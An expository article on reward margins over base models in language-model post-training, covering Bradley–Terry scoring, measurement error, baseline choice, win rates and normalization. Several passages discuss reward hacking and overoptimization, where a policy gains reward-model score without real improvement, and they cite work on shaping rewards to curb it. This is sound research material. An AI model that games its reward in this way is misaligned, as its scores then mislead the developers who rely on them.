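# Reward margins over a base model as a measure of post-training quality

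## What is a reward margin over a base model?

A reward margin over a base model is a number researchers use to express how much post-training improved a language model. To measure it, they use a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The reward model scores the post-trained model's answers and the base model's answers to the same prompts, and the margin is the post-trained model's average score minus the base model's. Papers report the margin as evidence that a training run worked and use it to compare training methods.

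The base model (or reference model) is the model as it was before the training in question. In some papers it is a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In others it is an instruction-tuned checkpoint, a saved version that already answers questions like an assistant. Readers need to know which one was used to interpret a margin.

### Post-training and its main methods

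Post-training is everything developers do to a pretrained model to make it useful. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the change with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his years in office and stops. Both outputs contain the right answer, but nearly any reader would prefer the second, so a reward model trained on readers' choices should score it higher.

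Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts with good responses, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format. The other methods usually start from an SFT checkpoint.

In reinforcement learning (RL) against a reward model, the model being trained is called the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The two dominant algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines both concisely. PPO limits how far a single update can shift a token's probability, and normally trains an extra network to estimate the expected score. GRPO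 does without the extra network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and rates each response by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's mean.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or new samples. It makes the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, measured against their likelihoods under the starting model.

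Best-of-n draws n responses from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it has to generate n responses for every answer.

### How a reward model gets its scores

The training data are comparisons in which people see several responses to one prompt and pick the best. People pick instead of grading because *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that they struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

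To turn choices into scores, researchers assume the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, over all pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the average of

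$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the predicted probability of the choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.31. The network is usually a language model with one small linear layer on top, which converts the model's internal state at the last token into the score.

The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. A raw score of 2.0 therefore can't be interpreted by itself, so the reward margin compares it with the scores of the base model's responses to the same prompt.

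### Definition and measurement

Write $\pi$ for the post-trained model, $\pi_0$ for the base model and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the prompts. The margin is

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)}[r(x_i,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_i)}[r(x_i,y)]\Big).$$

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) defines the reward gain as the bracketed difference for a single prompt. If the reward model adds the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt, that constant cancels in the difference.

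Evaluators estimate these expectations by sampling, because there are too many possible responses to compute them exactly. They first choose prompts, preferably ones that resemble the intended use and were not used in training. Both models then answer each prompt several times, under sampling settings that the report should state. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), for example, used 500 prompts and 10 responses to each. The same reward model scores all the responses. Evaluators then average each model's scores within each prompt, subtract the base model's average from the policy's, and average those differences over the prompts.

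Here is an invented example with four prompts, where each entry is a model's mean score over its sampled responses.

| Prompt | Post-trained model | Base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a tax form | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Fix a short program | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.8 |
| Write a limerick | 2.1 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Plan a week of meals | 0.6 | −1.6 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1.00 |

The margin is 1.00. How far to trust it depends on how much the differences vary from prompt to prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for paired differences $d_i$ with mean $\bar d$:

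$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

In the example, the standard error is 0.50. With only four prompts, a 95% interval has to use the wider t-distribution. It runs from about −0.6 to 2.6, which includes zero, so four prompts are too few to establish that the training helped. The same spread over 400 prompts would give a standard error of 0.05. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would double the example's standard error to 1.01, because some prompts score low for both models and subtracting within each prompt removes that shared variation.

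*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates error into prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the particular sample of questions. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only prediction noise. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang estimates that pairing scores by question and averaging over repeated responses cuts the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. These figures are for right-or-wrong scores. The same formulas apply to a continuous reward, but the reduction may differ.

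The standard error is computed over prompts because ten responses to each of 500 prompts are not 5,000 independent observations. It also needs a correction when prompts are related, such as several questions about one passage. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, is a poor way to reduce noise because it changes the model being tested. The standard error describes only one pair of checkpoints, so a claim that a training method yields a certain margin must also account for variation between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues thought this was their largest source of variance, and left error bars off their human evaluations because they had no estimate of it.

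### KL divergence, win rate and two similar terms

Papers rarely print the margin alone. Next to it there is often a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the base model's:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

One can estimate the KL divergence of the policy from the base model by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log of the ratio of their probability under the policy to their probability under the base model. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. At 8 nats, a target that Ziegler and colleagues set in one experiment, the policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 3,000 times as probable under the policy as under the base model. RL objectives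 usually subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

The win rate is the probability that a judge, human or machine, prefers one model's response to the other's on the same prompt. Unlike the margin, it doesn't measure how much better the preferred response is. If each row of the table above held one response from each model and the reward model were the judge, the post-trained model would win three times out of four, although the meal plan alone accounts for more than half of the margin. The win rate also depends on how ties are handled. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a Gemma model trained with DPO won 138 comparisons against its original instruction-tuned version, lost 155 and tied 507. The paper excludes the ties and reports a win rate of 47.1%.

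A pair margin is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected response in a fixed dataset, and the responses need not come from either model. The implicit reward used in DPO is a constant, beta, times the log of the trained model's probability of a response divided by the base model's probability of the same response.

### The choice of baseline

The same trained model can have a large margin or a tiny one. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) reports mean helpfulness rewards for OPT-350M, a small pretrained model: −2.89 before any post-training, −1.32 after SFT, and −1.15 after SFT followed by DPO. The final model's margin is 1.74 over the pretrained model and 0.17 over the SFT checkpoint. Both numbers are correct. The first describes the whole pipeline and the second describes what DPO added, and a reader who credits DPO with the first is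 wrong by a factor of ten. (The prompts matter too. On harmful prompts the final model scored −3.68 and the pretrained model −3.60, a slightly negative margin.)

The terminology is likely to cause confusion about which model is the base. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use "base" for a model that has already been through SFT. The initial policies in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* include a pretrained model, an SFT model and two instruction-tuned models.

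A reward margin over a pretrained model is high partly because the pretrained model loses points for format. It may continue the question instead of answering it, or answer and then ramble, as in the Bush example. A user would notice these faults, but a better prompt fixes some of them without any training, so it seems a stretch to credit the training method with all of the improvement in format.

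The InstructGPT work gives an early measure of how much prompting the base model matters. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to its base model, GPT-3, 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prefix of examples that put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and they chose the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. A prompted baseline can therefore also be slightly optimized against the reward model.

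Later work made the prompt more systematic. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt of three worked examples and some general instructions, 1,011 tokens in all, that gets a pretrained model to answer like an assistant. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on the first turn were:

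| Model and prompt | First-turn score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no examples | 6.25 | – |
| Pretrained, URIAL (three examples) | 6.95 | 35% |
| Pretrained, six examples | 7.81 | 77% |
| Instruction-tuned | 8.27 | 100% |

The 77% is probably a bit high, since a search chose the three additional examples for their effect on the MT-Bench score. On the second turn, URIAL raised the pretrained model's score only from 5.17 to 5.31, while the instruction-tuned model scored 7.73. Examples with two turns raised the pretrained model's score to as much as 6.71, so the prompt was partly responsible for the low score, but the model remained well behind the instruction-tuned one.

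The pretrained model's 6.25 also depended on favorable sampling settings. Zhao and colleagues found that temperature strongly affected pretrained models but barely affected instruction-tuned ones. Without random sampling, a pretrained Mistral-7B scored 6.61 with no examples, close to its 7.00 with URIAL. Two teams could therefore get different margins for the same pair of models if they used different temperatures.

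Mathematics benchmarks show the effect more starkly. They score answers with a checking program instead of a reward model, but the gain over a base model is calculated the same way. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a pretrained model, with two prompt templates and with the bare question, and got average accuracies of 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1% over five benchmarks. Given suitable training questions, RL raised accuracy to roughly 40% in all three cases, so the gain ranged from about 7 to about 32 points depending on the prompt format. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, forced the pretrained Olmo-3-7B to begin each response with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained with RL reached 75%, a gain of 33 points over the base model without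 the forced opening and no gain over the base model with it.

The margin also depends on how the scorer reads an answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded a model for writing its answer where the checking program could find it, whether or not the answer was right, and MATH-500 performance improved by about 29%. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) re-scored stored outputs from four pairs of 7B models, each consisting of a pretrained model and a version of it trained with RL. The new scoring program recognized an answer in the text as well as in the expected box. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0. A 32B pair trained with another recipe showed almost no such effect, so the share of the margin due to format has to be measured case by case.

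A reward model scores the whole response rather than only a boxed answer, so Lyu's percentages do not apply to reward margins. The remedy still applies, which is to give the pretrained model a reasonable prompt and measure again. A good report would state the margin over the bare pretrained model, over the same model with a prompt, and over the checkpoint where training started.

### Where margins appear

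Reward margins appear most often in training curves, which plot mean reward against training steps. The curve starts at the base model's mean, and its height above that point is the margin so far. Wang warns that these curves don't show data noise because they score the same questions at every step. In theory, the choice of questions could explain a wide gap between two curves, although on the coding benchmark Wang examined, data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise.

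Developers also choose checkpoints by mean reward. The InstructGPT team trained its SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes over the data, even though loss on held-out text began to worsen after the first. Further epochs still improved both human ratings and the reward-model score, which the team used to pick its final SFT model.

To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues plot the gain of PPO, GRPO and best-of-n against KL divergence, with one point per checkpoint or per value of n. Subtracting one margin from another cancels the base model's score, provided that the prompts and the reward model are the same. A shared baseline does distort ratios, because "twice the improvement" depends on where the improvement starts. Subtracting win rates against a shared baseline does not cancel the baseline's effect, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* notes beside its table that the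 figures are not head-to-head rankings.

Early work built the subtraction into the reward score. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) rescaled their reward model so that the base model's samples had mean 0 and variance 1, which made the policy's mean reward its margin over the base model. In 2022, the InstructGPT team instead set zero at the mean score of the labelers' written demonstrations. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes other projects that subtracted the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, either a human-written answer or a sample from the SFT model. A mean reward of 1.5 on an old training curve is therefore a margin over the base model if the 2019 convention was used, but over human demonstrations if the 2022 convention was used.

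## What does one unit of margin mean?

For a reward model trained on pairwise choices, a difference of 1 between two scores corresponds to log-odds of 1 that people prefer the higher-scoring response. If the post-trained model's response scores one unit above the base model's response to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. A raw score can't be interpreted this way, and interpreting an average of differences over many prompts requires more care.

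### Why raw scores do not compare across prompts

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding any function of the prompt alone, $c(x)$, to the reward $r(x,y)$ therefore leaves the loss unchanged, along with the ranking of responses to each prompt and the best-of-n choice. So a reward model may score answers to tax questions around 4 and limericks around −2 even though no annotator compared the two.

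The offset $c(x)$ cancels in the margin because it adds the same amount to both models' averages on a prompt. If the models answer different sets of prompts, the difference between the two sets' average offsets stays in the margin.

The offsets can be large. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the share of variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human helpfulness ratings, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the human ratings it was −0.01, or zero within the error of the estimate. On the older HelpSteer set, the share was 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen scorers and 0.26 for human ratings. Cutoffs on raw scores therefore transfer badly between datasets. For five of the six reward models, a cutoff that kept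 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

Some of the variation in raw scores between prompts is informative, though, because it reflects which prompts have good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of HelpSteer responses by raw score, then repeated the selection after subtracting the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The subtraction lowered the average human rating of the kept responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It shifted the selection away from prompts whose candidates people had rated highly.

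A reward margin doesn't measure how good either answer is, so a gain of 1 over a terrible answer counts the same as a gain of 1 over an excellent one. This is acceptable for a measure of improvement.

### Errors that do not cancel

Subtraction removes only what the two models' responses share. Suppose the reward model's score is a true score $q$ plus an offset and an error that depends on the response, $r(x,y)=q(x,y)+c(x)+e(x,y)$. On each prompt, the difference is then

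$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[q]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e].$$

The reward model's error cancels out of the margin only if it is the same on average for both models. For example, if a reward model adds 0.6 to any response formatted as a list, and the base model writes lists 20% of the time and the post-trained model 70%, then 0.30 of the margin comes from the bonus for lists.

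Training tends to strengthen these habits because the policy is rewarded for them. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on a raw helpfulness reward wrote more lists, and that models trained on a raw harmlessness reward increasingly told users to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional.

### Where the unit comes from

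Each added unit of reward difference multiplies the odds of a preference by $e$, about 2.72. A difference of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind these percentages. It assumes that each response has a fixed utility, and that an annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the chance that a random annotator picks $y_1$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. If it follows a standard normal distribution instead, a reward difference of 1 means an 84% chance that the annotator picks the higher-reward response.

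The unit of reward therefore depends on how much annotators disagree. If the biases are twice as spread out, the same gap in utility produces half the reward difference, because the reward model's scores measure utility relative to that spread. A margin of 1 can represent quite different improvements depending on whether the labels came from careful experts or hurried crowd workers.

Log-odds measure how consistently people choose one response over another, which is not quite the same as how much they care about the difference. For example, nearly everyone will pick the version of a paragraph without a typo, though hardly anyone will mind the typo much.

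Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds that the spread can vary from one comparison to the next. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in value times an attention multiplier, plus a default tendency such as a preference for a familiar format. A constant multiplier only rescales the reward, but a varying one makes the scale differ between comparisons. If annotators overlook an error in a fluent answer, they split about evenly between that answer and a correct one, so the reward model learns a difference near zero even though the true difference in value is large.

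Xing illustrates the size of such variation with an older perceptual experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 per step of difference for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. Those slopes imply that, on a one-step difference, the two would choose correctly 61% and 94% of the time. The experiment shows that evaluators can differ this much, but because its task had a right answer, it doesn't show that annotators of chatbot responses do.

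Even with uniform annotators, the data contain little information about the size of a difference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a binary choice records which response someone preferred but not by how much. Annotators typically compare a given pair of responses once. For that pair alone, the loss $-\log\sigma(d)$ keeps falling as the difference $d$ grows, so the best fit would be an infinite difference. The difference stays finite because training also fits other pairs with the same weights, runs for a limited number of steps and may use regularization. The learned sizes depend on how the network generalizes, and a reward model can rank responses well while getting the distances between them wrong. *ResponseRank* proposes adding evidence about the strength of a preference, such as how quickly an annotator chose or how many annotators agreed.

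Three of the six reward models in *Poolwise* don't use this scale. They learned to predict ratings instead of choices, so a difference of 1 in their helpfulness output doesn't necessarily mean a 73% preference.

### Normalizing a margin

Reward models use different scales, so a margin of 3 under one is not directly comparable to a margin of 1 under another. The usual remedy is to divide each margin by the standard deviation of the base model's rewards under the same reward model. If that standard deviation is 3.0 under the first reward model and 0.5 under the second, the margins become 1 and 2 standard deviations, so the second is now larger.

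Margins are better normalized by the standard deviation within prompts, which is the square root of the average variance among responses to the same prompt. The standard deviation over all responses to all prompts also includes the arbitrary offsets $c(x)$. If a share $s$ of the total variance lies between prompts, the overall standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{1-s}$ times the one within prompts. At the shares *Poolwise* reports for HelpSteer2, that factor ranges from 1.23 to 1.67. Normalizing by the overall standard deviation would therefore shrink some reward models' margins noticeably more than others', for reasons unrelated to the policy.

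Normalizing also ties the unit to the base model. A pretrained model whose answers vary widely has a large spread in reward, and an SFT checkpoint usually has a smaller one. If their spreads are 2.0 and 0.8, a raw margin of 1 becomes 0.5 over the pretrained model and 1.25 over the SFT checkpoint. The normalized margin therefore works best for comparing reward models on a fixed pair of language models.

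Dividing by a constant cannot correct a reward scale that is stretched unevenly. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to order responses correctly to pick the best one, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough for that purpose. But such a transformation can change which policy has the higher average reward. Suppose policy A always gives a response with reward 1, while policy B gives responses with rewards 0 and 1.8 equally often. A's average is 1.0 and B's is 0.9. If we replace each reward by its exponential, the responses stay in the same order, but A's average becomes 2.7 and B's becomes 3.5. The two reward models would produce identical best-of-n choices but rank the policies' margins differently, and no normalization would remove that difference.

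Dividing by a constant also doesn't correct errors that depend on the response. If lists account for 30% of the raw margin, they still account for 30% of the normalized margin.

### Average log-odds and average probability

Suppose now that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the reward model has learned the scores correctly. For a response $y$ from the post-trained model and a response $y_0$ from the base model,

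$$\log\frac{P(y\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y\succ y_0\mid x)}=r(x,y)-r(x,y_0).$$

Averaging both sides over prompts and over independently drawn responses turns the right-hand side into the margin $M$. The reward margin is therefore the average log-odds that the post-trained model's response beats the base model's. The win rate is the average probability of the same event:

$$W=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big)\big].$$

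The logistic function is curved, so $W$ is generally not $\sigma(M)$. Three invented cases, all with a mean margin of 1, show how much the two can differ. For simplicity, every pair of responses to a given prompt has the same difference.

| Difference in reward | Mean margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 on every prompt | 1 | 73% |
| +10 on a tenth of prompts, 0 on the rest | 1 | 55% |
| +19 on a tenth of prompts, −1 on the rest | 1 | 34% |

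If the margin is +10 on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest, the policy wins nearly all comparisons on that tenth and half of the others, so its overall win rate is $0.1\times1.00+0.9\times0.50=0.55$. If the margin is +19 on a tenth and −1 on the rest, the win rate is $0.1\times1.00+0.9\times0.27=0.34$. In the second case, training made nine answers in ten worse, but the mean margin is the same as if it had improved every answer by one unit.

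The win rate can also be higher than a uniform margin of 1 would give. If the reward rises by 5 on 90% of prompts and falls by 35 on the rest, the average margin is again 1, but the win rate is 89%.

When all the differences are small, the win rate is roughly 0.5 plus a quarter of the margin, because $\sigma(d)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac{d}{4}$ near zero. For differences between −1 and 1, this is accurate to within two percentage points. The approximation becomes less accurate as the differences spread out. If they are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 3, the win rate is about 61%, while the approximation gives 75%.

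Comparison data provide the least support for the large differences that dominate such a mean. A difference of 10 implies that annotators would choose the lower-scoring response about once in 22,000 comparisons, and a difference of 19 implies about once in 180 million. Nobody could collect enough judgments of one pair of responses to tell 10 from 19, so the reward model must be extrapolating. Yet changing the difference from 10 to 19 on a tenth of the prompts raises the margin by 0.9.

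The win rate isn't better for every purpose. If the base model produces gibberish on a tenth of prompts and training fixes those responses, the win rate rises by at most five points, and a user might well think that understates the improvement.

### Is win rate the only measure that counts?

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) considers any rule that assigns a number to a model $\pi$, given a distribution of prompts, people's preference probabilities and a comparison model $\pi_0$. It proves that only a form of win rate respects both people's preferences and how often each response occurs.

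Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with one prompt $x$, a model that always responds with $y$, and a base model that always responds with $y_0$. The number must then equal $h(P(y\succ y_0\mid x))$ for some strictly increasing function $h$, so a response that people prefer to $y_0$ more often must score higher. Without this condition, a model could score well by producing only the responses people reject.

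Prevalence-consistency requires that if a model behaves like $\pi_1$ with probability $a$ and like $\pi_2$ otherwise, its number is $a$ times the number for $\pi_1$ plus $1-a$ times the number for $\pi_2$. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of comparison models. Each response then counts in proportion to how often the model produces it.

The proof is short. Any distribution over a finite set of responses is a mixture of models that always give one response. Prevalence-consistency lets one split the prompts, then the policy, then the comparison model into such pieces, and preference-consistency gives the value of each piece. Adding them up yields

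$$\sum_{x}p(x)\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\sum_{y_0}\pi_0(y_0\mid x)\;h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the prompt. With $h(p)=p$ this is the ordinary win rate, and Zhang and Ranganath call the general form an *h*-win rate. Conversely, every such average satisfies both conditions.

The result excludes some familiar measures. Accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs fails prevalence-consistency because the model may almost never produce the responses in the pairs. The median difference across prompts also fails prevalence-consistency. Dividing a margin by the base model's standard deviation is harmless while the base model and prompts stay fixed, but it breaks the mixture rule when they change, because the standard deviation of a mixture is not the average of the standard deviations.

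The proof relies mostly on prevalence-consistency, and that is the condition to dispute. Someone who wants a model to vary its answers, or to perform evenly across prompts, will want a measure other than a plain average. The theorem shows that such a measure has to rest on something other than the preference data, not that it is wrong to want one.

The margin is itself an *h*-win rate, as Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge. Setting $h(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ gives the average log-odds, which equals $M$ under Bradley–Terry. The theorem therefore can't tell us whether to use the margin or the ordinary win rate, since they differ only in the choice of $h$. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. Moving a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as moving it from 50% to 91%.

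If Bradley–Terry holds, the choice of $h$ doesn't affect which model is ideal. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a model that always gives a highest-reward response maximizes every $h$-win rate against every comparison model. The choice does affect the ranking of the imperfect models that training produces, as the invented cases show. Zhang and Ranganath also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on objectives with three different functions $h$, including log-odds and plain probability, and none was consistently best. Optimization success predicted the final win rate better than the choice of $h$ did, so in practice the choice may matter more for reporting results than for training.

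### When no score fits the preferences

The defender's reply assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which requires more than a consistent order. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, then under the model they must prefer A to C 78% of the time, because log-odds add. No single score per response can fit any other figure, even if people still prefer A to C more often than not.

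Xing states that scores that reproduce the preferences exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Intransitive preferences violate this condition. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 1.22. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal. A model that always answers A then has a margin of zero over one that always answers B, even though people prefer its answer 60% of the time.

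The cycle also makes the meaning of a margin depend on the baseline. A policy's margin over a pretrained model equals, by definition, its margin over the SFT checkpoint plus the checkpoint's margin over the pretrained model. Average log-odds of real preferences need not add up this way. In the cycle, the model that answers A beats the one that answers B, which beats the one that answers C, which beats the one that answers A, and a single reward score cannot represent all three preferences.

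A fitted margin can have the wrong sign even when preferences are transitive. In an example from Xing, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. But B's large majority over C raises its score so much that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. A policy that answers A would then have a negative margin over a base model that answers B.

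The evidence suggests such inconsistency is real but modest. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the weighted squared log-odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%. The test rejected every possible set of scores (p = 0.008), although p rose to 0.06 when ties counted as half a win. The best scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The analysis pools many prompts and voters and gives each model one score, so it doesn't show how often single responses to one prompt form cycles.

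Zhang and Ranganath offer suggestive evidence at the level of responses. On OpenAssistant data, where annotators rank all the responses to a prompt, a reward model predicted choices correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a judge that reads both responses together. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain separate pairs, the judge did better, at 85.2% to the reward model's 81.4%. A larger judge model supplied the labels in both cases, so the results are only indirect evidence about people's choices.

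### Capping large margins

A few huge differences can dominate the mean, and one remedy is to compress them before averaging. Researchers developed such transforms mainly to reduce overoptimization, in which a policy keeps gaining reward without improving, but the transforms also change what a unit of reward means.

In their 2024 work on transforming rewards, Wang and colleagues start from a definition of a good response as one that people would prefer to a reference response for the same prompt. They want the trained model to behave like the base model conditioned on giving a good response, so its probabilities should be proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. Training that maximizes a utility $u$ minus the KL divergence has its optimum at probabilities proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)}$. Matching the two gives $u=\log P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$, which under Bradley–Terry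 is

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Well below the reference, $u$ rises by about one for each unit of reward. Above it, $u$ levels off at zero. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Compared with the base model, training on the raw reward multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about ten, while training on $u$ multiplies it by 1.01.

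By default, Wang and colleagues set the reference for helpfulness at the 85th percentile of the SFT base model's rewards on the prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses. The transform is curved, so it needs a reference for each prompt; otherwise the arbitrary offset $c(x)$ would determine where the curve bends. Their ablation fits this account. Centering alone left the results unchanged, since it does not alter the optimum, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made them worse.

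A small PaLM 2 model trained with both parts had a higher win rate against the SFT model than one trained on the raw reward, at every KL divergence tested and under two evaluators. At matched KL, it also gave fewer responses with very high rewards and fewer with very low ones.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Preference As Reward (PAR), which maximizes the average probability of beating a reference response instead of the average log-odds. The training reward is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}))$, averaged over one or more reference responses from the SFT model. Its mean over the policy's responses is the win rate over the SFT model implied by the reward model's scores.

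The sigmoid and log-sigmoid transforms treat bad failures differently. A policy that gains 2 on nine-tenths of prompts and loses 8 on the rest has a mean margin of 1. Its win rate is 79%, so it scores well above the unchanged base model's 50% under PAR. With the base model's own score as the reference, its average log-sigmoid is −0.91, below the unchanged model's −0.69. The sigmoid is bounded in both directions, while the log-sigmoid has no lower bound and keeps falling as a response gets worse.

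Fu and colleagues compared several rewards by training Gemma2-2B on each with PPO for one pass over the data. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained models' responses to the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts against the SFT model's, with an adjustment for response length.

| Training reward | Win rate over the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
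| Log-sigmoid centered on the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Standardizing did not help, which fits the point that division leaves a reward model's errors in place. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum did help, which is more surprising because at any moment it is also just a shift and a division. It probably helped because dividing the reward by a larger number strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. In a second pass over the data, the win rate with min-max rescaling declined, while PAR's stayed high.

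The log-sigmoid's 47.6% looks inconsistent with the earlier PaLM 2 results, but Wang and colleagues tried many KL penalty strengths, whereas this comparison used a single weak one, under which training on the raw score collapsed completely. The table mostly shows which rewards hold up over long training with a weak KL penalty. Fu and colleagues note that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. PAR's advantage was also smaller under GRPO, which already centers and rescales rewards within each prompt. With Qwen3-4B under GRPO, the raw reward did slightly better than PAR, with a win rate of about 84% against 81%.

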